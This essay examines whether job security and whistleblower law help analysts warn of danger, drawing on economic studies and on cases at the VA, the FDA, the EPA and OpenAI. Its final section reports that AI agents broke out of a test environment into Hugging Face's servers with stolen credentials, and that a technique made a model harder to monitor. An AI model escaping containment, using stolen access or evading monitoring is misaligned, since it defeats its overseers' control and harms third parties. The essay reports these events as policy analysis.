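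Money can partly replace protection. When appeals courts made False Claims Act suits more rewarding, people filed more of them, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, which suggests that the additional suits were not mostly weak. But the awards come out of money recovered for the government, so an analyst who warns that a model might shut down hospital monitors has no award to claim. Large rewards may also discourage people from telling their managers first, according to a theoretical model by accounting professor Ronghuo Zheng, described in the McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*.

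An employee whose retaliation complaint fails may still change how her company behaves. *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, from the watchdog group POGO, describes a study of 317 listed companies whose employees complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. Financial misconduct at those companies later fell relative to similar companies. OSHA seldom ruled for such employees, so any deterrent effect probably came from the exposure rather than the rulings. The companies may also have attracted regulators' attention for other reasons at the same time.

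### Leaving instead of objecting

The calculation so far leaves out a third choice, resigning quietly. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He argued that when exit is easy, people use voice less, and that those who care most about quality are often the first to go. But he also thought that managers listen more carefully to people who could leave, and that loyalty keeps some people arguing for longer before they leave.

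The rival's offer therefore has two opposite effects on the AI researcher. It lets her object without fear of ruin, but if the rival would replace all of her shares, she loses nothing by leaving and might lose the offer if she objects first. If she left without objecting, her company would lose the person best able to explain the danger and might never learn why she left. A civil servant with few outside options has more reason to argue, provided her job is safe. Without tenure, she is in the worst position, because she could lose her job for speaking and would struggle to find another.

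Dissenters who stay in their jobs can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in President Lyndon Johnson's government, where colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters. Because everyone knew what they would say, their objections were easier to discount. An analyst whom managers cannot fire may be discounted in the same way.

### Tenure and expertise

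Job security might also affect whether anyone discovers the danger. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) built a mathematical model of why officials would make the effort to learn things that are useful only in their own agency.

The model has two periods. In each, a legislature sets a limit *D* on an official's freedom, and she chooses a policy *x* between −*D* and *D*. The result is *y* = *x* + *ω*, where *ω* stands for everything she cannot control. The legislature wants *y* to be as close to zero as possible. The official can become an expert, at a cost to herself, and learn *ω* before she chooses *x*. Officials whom Gailmard and Patty call "zealots" care about the result but want a different one than the legislature does. "Slackers" care only about pay. In the second period, private employers pay more than the government.

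A numerical example shows how tenure can affect whether an official acquires expertise. Suppose acquiring expertise takes a zealot 10 units of effort and brings her 7 units of satisfaction in the first period. If she stays for the second, the legislature will trust her with more freedom, which brings her another 9 units, less 3 in forgone pay. With complete job security, expertise is worth 7 + 6 = 13 units to her, so she acquires it. With only a 40% chance of keeping her job, it is worth 7 + (0.4 × 6) = 9.4 units, so she doesn't.

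This example assumes that any replacement would be a slacker. If half of all recruits were zealots, expertise would be worth only 9.5 units to the analyst even with complete job security, because she could leave and hope that her successor would do the work. In a large team of dedicated analysts, each may have less reason to master a tedious subject.

In this model, slackers leave the government when other employers pay more, because they gain nothing from wider freedom. They stay only if the government pays better, in which case everyone else stays too. Critics' common complaint that tenure shelters slackers is therefore more plausible for jobs that pay well by local standards than for engineers who could double their salaries at a private company.

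Zealots create a different problem, because they use their expertise to move policy towards what they want. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature can have politicised experts or none, but not the neutral experts civil service reformers hoped for. The legislature may do better without experts when a subject is simple or when officials' aims are very different from its own.

The model fits safety analysts only partly. Its official makes decisions, while an analyst advises someone else, and the model does not cover whether she reports honestly. But it gives a reason to doubt that tenure is enough. In the model, officials acquire expertise only if they expect both to keep their jobs and to have some influence, so analysts may stop studying safety problems if their agency never dismisses them but never listens to them either.

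The argument also applies less well to AI companies. An analyst who learns how to test models for hacking ability can use that skill to get a job at another laboratory, and so has a reason to learn it even without tenure. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled pay and promotion in public agencies and found that the best policies depend greatly on whether private employers value the expertise.

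### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce what a worker loses if she is fired for complaining, which is *L* in the calculation, but they do not stop her employer from firing her. After the increases, employees complained more often to the regulator about workplace safety, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely.

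This is good evidence that the fear of losing a job keeps some people quiet. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the extra complaints, because more complaints lead to more inspections, and inspectors may find violations that no complaint mentioned.

A study of sexual harassment tested the effect in the opposite direction. In 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and its duration from 26 weeks to 20, so the most a person could receive fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026) examined the harassment charges that workers filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

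They could not observe victims who stayed silent, so they looked at the strength of the charges that were filed. If workers become more afraid of losing their jobs, those with weaker or less serious cases should be the first to stop filing, and the commission should find merit in a larger share of the remaining charges. After North Carolina's cuts, that share rose by seven percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to other states. It also rose when unemployment went up. The method assumes that harassment did not become more severe for other reasons.

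If safety analysts followed the same pattern, a frightened analyst might still report a cracked valve but not an odd reading she couldn't yet explain, even though odd readings can be the earliest sign of a serious fault. An employer who saw only strong warnings might conclude that the system was working well.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI companies. A cut of $7,000 matters much less to a researcher who might lose $200,000 in shares. Also, most workers in both studies were reporting things that were already illegal, whereas a dissenting analyst may be predicting an accident that no rule covers.

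People also respond to signs that someone will act on their reports. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that tips from nearby employees rose by about 15% after regulators issued press releases. The releases added no job protection, but employees may have learned from them where to report, or become convinced that the regulator would investigate, which would raise *q*.

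### When dismissal becomes riskier for the employer

The study closest to the choice between tenure and at-will employment is *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022). It examined the public policy exception, the rule that Gordon Tameny relied on against Arco. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Courts adopted it at different times, mostly when a suitable case happened to reach them. Johnson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in workplace injuries in states that had just adopted it with changes in states that had not.

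Johnson and colleagues measured injuries mainly by counting OSHA inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of several workers, and checked the results against separate records of deaths at work. The exception reduced injury rates by 11–13%. Rates began to fall in the year of adoption, fell further the next year and stayed lower for at least five years. Before adoption, injury rates in the adopting states had followed a similar trend to those in other states. Employers also complied better with safety regulations. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the exception explains about 14% of the national decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

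Whistleblower statutes had a less certain effect. In the simplest comparison they reduced injuries by about 8%, but the estimate changed with the method and was not always statistically significant. Statutes that protected workers who claimed compensation for injuries made no detectable difference. Johnson and colleagues think this is because most of the statutes allowed only compensation, while an employee who sues under the public policy exception can seek punitive damages. Statutes with larger penalties reduced injuries more. SB 53's $10,000 penalty may therefore deter little by itself.

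The exception also worked much better in unionised workplaces, where the union could explain the law to workers and help them use it. Many civil servants have a union that can do this, but AI analysts usually have to find their own lawyers.

Johnson and colleagues (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2024) measured whether people got hurt, which is what a safety analyst ultimately cares about. But the exception to at-will employment they studied protected both injured workers who claimed compensation and workers who reported hazards, so some or most of the improvement may have come from the compensation claims, which directly raise an employer's insurance premiums. A warning about an AI model does not raise a company's costs in this way, and the company has no record of past accidents to learn from if the accident it fears has never happened.

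Johnson and colleagues also ran a rough test of a protection closer to tenure, the "good faith" exception that some states adopted. In principle it requires just cause for every dismissal, although courts apply it mainly to the timing of dismissals. The exception at first appeared to have a large effect on injuries, but the estimate fell by half and lost statistical significance once they controlled for regional differences and each state's own trend. They therefore found firm evidence that a rule against retaliation improves safety, but not that requiring just cause improves it further.

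Laws that protect speech outside the company may help too. Many states have laws that let people quickly defeat lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues compared the same company's workplaces in different states and found that injuries fell significantly where states had adopted such laws. The reductions were larger in industries where workers change jobs easily, which supports Hirschman's suggestion that being able to leave can make people more willing to speak or employers more willing to listen.

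The good faith exception seems to matter more for invention than for safety. In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) found that laws against unjust dismissal led to more innovation and more new companies, particularly laws that forbid employers to act in bad faith. They argue that an at-will employer can wait until an employee makes a valuable discovery, then threaten to fire her unless she accepts a smaller share of the profits. Employees who foresee this put less effort into risky ideas.

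An analyst might similarly avoid a long and uncertain investigation if her managers could dismiss her before it produced anything. But a company wants its engineers' inventions, even if it would like to pay less for them, while it may not want an analyst's warnings at all. A law that encourages invention therefore might not encourage warnings.

### Civil service reforms as experiments

The Pendleton Act allows a test inside government because it reached post offices in two waves. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) uses newly digitised postal records from 1875 to 1901 to compare cities that had reformed with cities that had not yet done so. A 2023 draft of the paper covered more than 2,300 cities. After the reform, postal workers made fewer delivery errors and became more productive. *The Postal Service Needs Real Fiscal and Hiring Reform*, an opinion article in The American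 Spectator, puts the fall in errors at 11%. The improvements were greatest in election years, when the winning party would otherwise have replaced many of the staff.

The timing suggests that much of the benefit came from keeping experienced people. But the Act also changed hiring and did not generally require cause for dismissal, so the results do not isolate the effect of tenure.

Sorting mail also differs from judging whether a rocket is safe, because misdelivered letters are easy to count and postmasters want fewer of them. A safety analyst's best work may delay something her superiors want, and they may never find out whether she was right. The postal study supports tenure as a way to keep knowledge inside an agency. That knowledge helps an analyst recognise a danger, but the study doesn't show that she will keep raising it when her superiors resist.

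Several states have since reduced civil service protections. Texas abolished its central merit system in 1985. Georgia made everyone it hired after 1 July 1996 an at-will employee, and in 2001 Florida removed tenure from about 16,000 managers and supervisors. Researchers have studied these reforms mainly by surveying and interviewing personnel officials, who can describe changes in hiring and discipline but may not know which warnings their colleagues withheld.

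Georgia's cut-off date put tenured and at-will employees in the same offices, doing the same work for the same managers. A researcher could have compared how often the two groups objected in writing. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the at-will staff were newer and longer-serving employees gave up their tenure if they accepted a promotion into an at-will post.

The federal reclassification of June 2026 could serve as another natural experiment. Researchers could measure how often scientists recorded disagreement before and after losing tenure, and compare the change with that among similar scientists who kept it. They would need agencies' internal reviews and memos, which are harder to obtain than postal records. They would also have to account for the administration's selection of mostly senior posts, because senior people's reasons for speaking or keeping quiet may differ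 from those of the analysts who report to them.

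## Government analysts who objected

Few of the workers in the studies of unemployment benefits and dismissal law did anything like safety analysis. The employees involved in disputes at three federal agencies did work much closer to it. A data specialist at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that an AI tool was slowing veterans' claims. An epidemiologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) testified that managers had resisted his findings about a painkiller. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a public letter against their agency's policies.

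These disputes became public because a court ruled, a Senate committee held a hearing or the staff published a letter. An analyst who persuades her manager seldom makes the news, and there is no record of one who decides to say nothing. The cases can therefore show how protection worked in these disputes, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

### The VA's claims tool

In October 2020, a technologist joined the VA as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a temporary federal position, to help shorten the wait for disability benefit decisions (Santiago, 2026, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*). The VA was relying on an AI tool called the Claims Attributes API (CAAPI), which it expected to cut three to five days from each decision.

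The tool translated veterans' words into the VA's categories, so that "ringing in the ear" became "tinnitus". Previously, 98.2% of attempts to automate this step had failed, and claims waited about five extra days for a person to do it. A VA technology official told Federal News Network that the number of successfully automated claims tripled almost overnight. *VA using machine learning to deliver Veterans benefits faster*, published by the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, reports that the tool processed more than 400,000 claims without human help and saved $1.5 million in labour costs.

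The fellow tested the tool and concluded that it made wrong predictions and that the VA's data did not support the promised gains. He told his supervisor in March 2021. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool delayed them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks.

A tool can save labour and still lengthen the wait. *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021), a government blog post by a fellow in the same VA office, quite possibly the same man, compared claims the tool entered in the VA's system with claims staff entered. The tool entered claims about five hours sooner, but they took an average of 88.2 days from receipt to closure, compared with 83 days for the others. Staff kept adding and deleting details after a claim was in the system, so entering it sooner did little to shorten the remaining steps.

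The VA had not assigned claims to the tool at random, so the two groups of claims may have differed in other ways. Those assigned to the tool listed fewer medical conditions, which should have made them quicker to decide. Staff kept about 84% of the conditions entered by each method. This is some evidence against the complaint about wrong predictions, although staff may not have caught every error.

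The fellow described the problems in a blog post in April, with the VA's approval. The agency repackaged the tool and put it back into use without changing the underlying classifier. In May the fellow took his objections to the chief technology officer. By July the VA had withdrawn the tool, saying that its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed him on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

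His warning appears to have worked, since the agency eventually gave the same reason for withdrawing the tool that he had been giving for four months. But he lost his job. Agencies usually place such temporary appointments in the excepted service, where his roughly nine months of work were too few to earn tenure, so he could challenge his removal only as retaliation.

Employees without tenure can sometimes get faster help. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Obtains Stay, Files Complaint on Behalf of VA Employee Removed* (2025) describes another VA whistleblower, who was still on probation. The MSPB halted that employee's removal indefinitely while the case continued, but no such order kept the fellow at work.

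### Five years to a preliminary ruling

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The fellow joins the VA |
| March 2021 | He warns his supervisor about the tool |
| April 2021 | He publishes a blog post about its problems, with the VA's approval |
| May 2021 | He takes his concerns to the chief technology officer |
| By July 2021 | The VA withdraws the tool |
| 7 July 2021 | The VA removes him |
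| October 2024 or later | After the MSPB dismisses his appeal, he goes to the Federal Circuit |
| 22 September 2026 | The Federal Circuit reverses the MSPB's dismissal |

The date of his petition to the Federal Circuit is inferred from its case number, 25-1114, because the court numbers cases by a year that begins in October.

The court decided only that the MSPB should have heard the fellow's case, not whether the VA had retaliated. To get a hearing, he had to make "non-frivolous" allegations, which the Federal Circuit's *Yomi v. MSPB* (2025) defines as assertions that, if proven, could establish the matter at issue. The MSPB thought he had not met this standard, but the court called his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported".

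The fellow had alleged gross mismanagement, which the Federal Circuit and the MSPB had earlier defined as a management decision that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to an agency's ability to do its work. If the employee is criticising a lawful policy, the error must also be "not debatable among reasonable people". Teresa Chambers did not have to meet that test because she was warning of danger, whereas the fellow was warning of delay and error. The court noted that the VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year, and found it plausible that using an unmodified tool on live claims was a sufficiently serious error.

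His data on 716,000 cases probably mattered a great deal, because an employee's own belief in his disclosure is not enough, as the same court confirmed in *Herman v. DOJ* (2026). An analyst who merely distrusted the VA's tool would have had a much weaker claim.

Even so, the test works poorly for technical disputes. In early 2021 the VA had figures suggesting that the tool saved money, and a reasonable official might have trusted them until someone ran the larger analysis. If the MSPB finds that the decision was still debatable in May 2021, the fellow could lose even though the agency adopted his view in July.

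One judge agreed with the result but cautioned in a concurring opinion that it should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to reduce its backlog. The judge also wrote that the agency seemed "unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. The two points are compatible because an agency can try a doubtful tool and still keep the person who measures the results.

The MSPB must now decide whether the fellow's disclosures were protected and whether they contributed to his removal. The chief technology officer heard his concerns in May and recommended ending his contract about two months later, which is good evidence of a connection. The VA could still win by showing, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have ended his temporary appointment anyway. His satisfactory rating would make it hard for the VA to blame poor work. Even if he wins, he may not be able to return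 to the work, because his fellowship would probably have ended long before.

An employee of an AI company who made the same discovery would have less legal protection. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 covers mismanagement, so she would have to show that the delays broke a law or created a danger. If her company had supplied the tool under a federal contract, she could try the contractor statute, which covers gross mismanagement of a contract.

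Other VA cases have also taken years. Yvonne Rough's MSPB case has a 2021 case number, and she lost at the Federal Circuit, representing herself, in November 2025 (*Rough v. DVA*, 2025). But the fellow's wait does not show how long such cases normally take, since GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2025) found that the length of VA retaliation cases had fluctuated since fiscal 2020.

In May 2021, while the fellow was still at the VA, members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would have helped him. The bill would have let federal whistleblowers go to a district court if the MSPB had not ruled within 180 days, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Appellate Court Sides with VA Whistleblower in Overruling MSPB Decision*. Congress did not enact it.

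The VA has continued to automate its claims process. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, November 2026) reported that employees were blaming an automated tool for mistakes that could delay or deny benefits. That tool may be unrelated to the one the fellow tested, but the VA still needs staff who are willing to report such problems.

### David Graham and Vioxx

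David Graham had worked at the FDA for 20 years when he testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 November 2004. He was associate director for science and medicine in the Office of Drug Safety, which studied medicines already on the market. His office could recommend a warning or a withdrawal, but the Office of New Drugs, which had approved those medicines, had more say in the decision.

Graham and his colleagues had studied Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, using the records of 1.4 million patients of the health care company Kaiser Permanente in California. They estimated that high doses more than tripled the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, compared with the rival drug Celebrex. Because few patients took such doses, the true risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 10 times as high as with Celebrex.

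In August 2004, as Graham prepared to present the results at a conference in France, he concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting. According to Graham, the director of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he revise it because the FDA was not considering such a warning. The FDA described the exchange as normal scientific debate and said he had revised his conclusions voluntarily.

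Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September, after its own clinical trial found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in people who took it for more than 18 months. Graham's warning therefore did not cause the withdrawal, and he testified seven weeks later, when the drug no longer endangered new patients. He told the senators that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and cardiac deaths in the United States, and named five other drugs whose safety he thought the FDA should re-examine.

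The pressure continued that autumn, when a senior FDA official contacted *The Lancet* to question the integrity of the study, which the journal was about to publish. Graham postponed publication until January 2005. He had also asked for help from the Government Accountability Project, a group that represents whistleblowers. The group said it then received anonymous calls accusing Graham of bullying and scientific misconduct, and that it traced them to FDA management. It checked the accusations, rejected them and took him on as a client.

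As a career scientist, Graham had tenure and whistleblower protection, and federal law protected his right to testify to Congress. The FDA did not dismiss him, so no court had to test these protections.

Graham also had a powerful ally in the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, who would introduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act two decades later. Grassley publicly warned the FDA not to retaliate, and objected to reports that it might transfer Graham out of drug safety. Tenure does not prevent such a transfer, and a retaliation case can take years, but a committee chairman can send a letter the same week. A junior reviewer would have had many of the same legal rights, but a senator probably would not have been following the case.

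In February 2005 a panel of outside advisers to the FDA voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The close vote suggests that Graham would have struggled to show that the FDA's position was "not debatable among reasonable people", but the law did not require him to show this because he was warning of a danger rather than mismanagement.

His testimony seems to have had more influence on later policy. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Graham deserves only part of the credit, because several investigations had recommended reform. The FDA also kept his expertise. In 2010 he published a large study of Avandia, a diabetes drug, which found a higher risk of stroke, heart failure and death than with a similar medicine. The agency restricted Avandia that September, but lifted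 the main restrictions in 2013 after a new analysis of a clinical trial was more reassuring.

Graham was probably not the only FDA scientist who felt pressure. In a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18% of responding reviewers said they had felt pressured to approve or recommend a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. Very few ever described such pressure to a Senate committee. Reviewers and managers may understand "pressure" differently, and the survey did not establish whether the reservations were correct.

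### The EPA dissent letter

On 30 June 2025, EPA employees published a "Declaration of Dissent" addressed to the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin. More than 170 gave their names, and about 100 others signed anonymously. They accused the EPA's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, dismantling the agency's research office and promoting a culture of fear. They also argued that the EPA's actions contradicted its own assessments of asbestos, mercury and greenhouse gases.

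Three days later the EPA put 139 of the signers on paid leave while it investigated them. It said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for career staff who unlawfully undermined or sabotaged the administration's agenda. It also objected that they had signed with their official titles, and said the letter misled the public about the agency's work. In late August it began dismissing a small number of them, and it suspended dozens of others without pay, reportedly for two weeks. In December 2025, six former employees appealed to the MSPB, arguing that the agency had violated their right to free speech.

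Tenure protected these employees better against removal than against lesser actions. Those whom the EPA removed could appeal and make it prove cause, if they had completed their qualifying periods. Paid leave and suspensions of 14 days or less do not trigger the same appeal. An agency can therefore put a large group of dissenters on paid leave for weeks, and suspend them without pay for two weeks, without having to justify itself to the MSPB unless they allege retaliation.

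The Whistleblower Protection Act probably covers only part of the letter. A judge following the Federal Circuit's approach in Chambers's case would assess each statement separately. The passage about asbestos might qualify if the signers could identify a specific danger resulting from the agency's decisions. A general complaint about ignoring science looks more like a policy disagreement.

The First Amendment may help the signers more. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for an Illinois teacher after a school board dismissed him for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. Some of his statements were false, but the board had not shown that he made them knowingly or recklessly, or that the letter had disrupted the school. Like the teacher's letter, signing a public protest was not part of the EPA employees' jobs, so they can avoid the rule that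 defeated Richard Ceballos, the Los Angeles prosecutor.

The VA fellow's position is almost the opposite. He reported a measured fault to his superiors as part of his work. The whistleblower statute protects that kind of disclosure, but the First Amendment usually does not. An analyst who wants both protections would need to describe a specific danger and do so outside her official duties.

The EPA can argue that it needs to trust the people who carry out its policies, and that readers might have mistaken a letter listing many job titles for an official statement. These arguments could justify asking the signers to add a disclaimer, and perhaps reprimanding anyone who broke a clear rule about using titles. They are weaker reasons to dismiss a scientist, particularly if the agency cannot show that the letter interfered with anyone's work.

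The letter did not change the policies it criticised. On 18 July, less than three weeks after the letter appeared, the EPA announced that it would close its research office, one of the main steps the signers had opposed. They had objected to a large part of the administration's programme, and an agency is much less likely to abandon that than a single faulty tool.

Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had published a similar protest three weeks before the EPA letter. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, disputed parts of it but called respectful dissent productive and met some of the signers. The same laws applied at both agencies, so their different responses that summer came from their leaders. In November 2025 the NIH put one of the protest's organisers, Jenna Norton, on paid leave.

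## AI company staff who objected

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. Their work had included keeping AI models' reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. Unlike the EPA when it removed tenured staff over a protest letter, OpenAI did not have to state its reasons or face appeals.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI then gave two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR released a detailed report in late August. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the three dismissals on 1 October, and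 OpenAI confirmed them the same day.

### What each side says

OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no specifics. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face break-in. The company told another reporter that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the complaint.

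The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The table combines the letter with their online posts.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
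| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | Board members and senior executives knew about his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
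| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that a new technique made the model harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

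Press reports contain a more serious allegation, which *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal) describes as a suspected leak of model designs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. If one of the researchers did pass on an unreleased design without permission, most employers would treat that as grounds for dismissal. But disappearing messages are an ordinary privacy setting, and switching them on does not show what anyone wrote.

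OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks that autumn. According to the Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

Nobody appears to dispute that Korbak dealt with METR for OpenAI or that Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke any rule and whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni called the reasons a pretext. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo, quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the company does "not terminate employees for raising concerns".

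### What a cause rule would have required

No court or agency appears to have ruled on these dismissals, so the legal conclusions here and in the cases below are analysis.

If OpenAI had been a federal agency and the three had had tenure, it would have had to give each of them specific written reasons, normally 30 days before removal, and a chance to answer. Korbak says he learned the reason at a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "The way you communicated with METR" would not have been specific enough. The agency would have had to identify particular messages, name the rule they broke, and prove its account on appeal.

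A federal agency in OpenAI's position would also have had to defend the penalty. One of the 12 *Douglas* factors is how clearly the agency told the employee about the rule. The researchers say OpenAI was writing its policies during an unprecedented investigation. A judge who believed them might reduce a removal to a suspension, even if Korbak had technically broken a rule.

Balesni's case would probably depend on whether the agency could show that the documents he shared were still sensitive after he edited them, or that he needed an approval he did not get. He says he checked with his managers throughout, so they would be the obvious witnesses. Wang seems to have the easiest case to win if her account is complete, because few judges would uphold a removal for one mistaken click that she reported herself. But OpenAI says each of the three broke its policies more than once, and a hearing would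 have tested that claim too.

A rule requiring cause for dismissal might not have saved their jobs. If the agency's rules forbade disappearing messages for official business, it could charge them with using such messages without proving what the messages contained. But they would at least have known the charge against them.

### Why SB 53 probably does not help them

All three were probably covered employees under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, since their work concerned models that deceive or escape their developers. The subject of their objection might also qualify for the law's protection. If companies can no longer follow a model's reasoning, they may not notice when it evades their control, and a researcher could reasonably believe that this might one day kill more than 50 people.

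SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups. He thought there probably should not be one, but added that this did not make the dismissals right.

There is a reasonable case for his view, since a regulator has legal duties and can order a company to act, while a private group has no such authority and no obligation to keep secrets unless it signs an agreement. But a government office may not have anyone who can tell whether a technical warning is sound, and the staff of METR or Redwood may be able to.

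The researchers' best claim under SB 53 would therefore concern what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives. If he warned them of a catastrophic danger, that was probably a protected disclosure. Once he showed that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to meet the clear and convincing standard. Its investigation records would then be central to the case, and citing "a breach of trust" would no longer be enough.

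His own account makes this claim harder to prove, because he says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside organisations. SB 53 allows that reason. If a court accepted it as the true one, he would have to persuade the court that his internal warnings also played a part, perhaps by showing that the executives who heard them took part in the decision.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act might have helped Korbak more, because he could have argued that METR was investigating on OpenAI's behalf. He would still have had to show that he was reporting a danger or a violation rather than answering routine questions. Greenblatt also worked for an organisation that OpenAI had invited in, but the argument is weaker for private chats outside the investigation. Sayidali and colleagues report that Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections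 in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which usually passes.

The VA fellow who tested the claims tool had no tenure either, but he avoided this problem by taking his findings to his superiors.

### Congress, California and the effect on colleagues

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which may be fair in the everyday sense even if no statute covers them. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any, and the researchers do not appear to have announced a lawsuit or settlement by early December.

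The letter, citing *The New York Times*, also says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Even full protection against dismissal would not have changed that answer. Over the summer, Casar had asked OpenAI about the break-in, but its reply did not mention the warnings.

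Those two employees chose recipients that SB 53 covers. It is less clear whether the law covers their subject, because nothing suggests that the break-in killed anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. To be protected, they would have needed to warn of something much worse than what happened, or to show that OpenAI had promised better monitoring in its published safety framework.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already investigating the break-in when the dismissals became public. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September. There is no public evidence that OpenAI thought the three were talking to investigators, although the timing may look suspicious. If they had been talking to investigators, SB 53 might well have protected them.

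In November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The allegations concern OpenAI's models rather than its treatment of staff, but the earlier warnings could become evidence of what executives knew, and employees who gave them might have to testify.

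Korbak and colleagues say people still at OpenAI are now afraid to speak, and Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". They had worked with these people for years and may well be right, but they had a personal interest in the dispute, and no independent survey supports or contradicts them.

Staff fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. An engineer who knows that three people lost their jobs over sensitive information, but doesn't know what they did with it, may decide to stop answering an evaluator's questions. Employers often keep the details of dismissals private, partly to avoid being sued for defamation, and OpenAI may also have had secrets to protect, but it could still have published the rule. The three asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and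 the research leader wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

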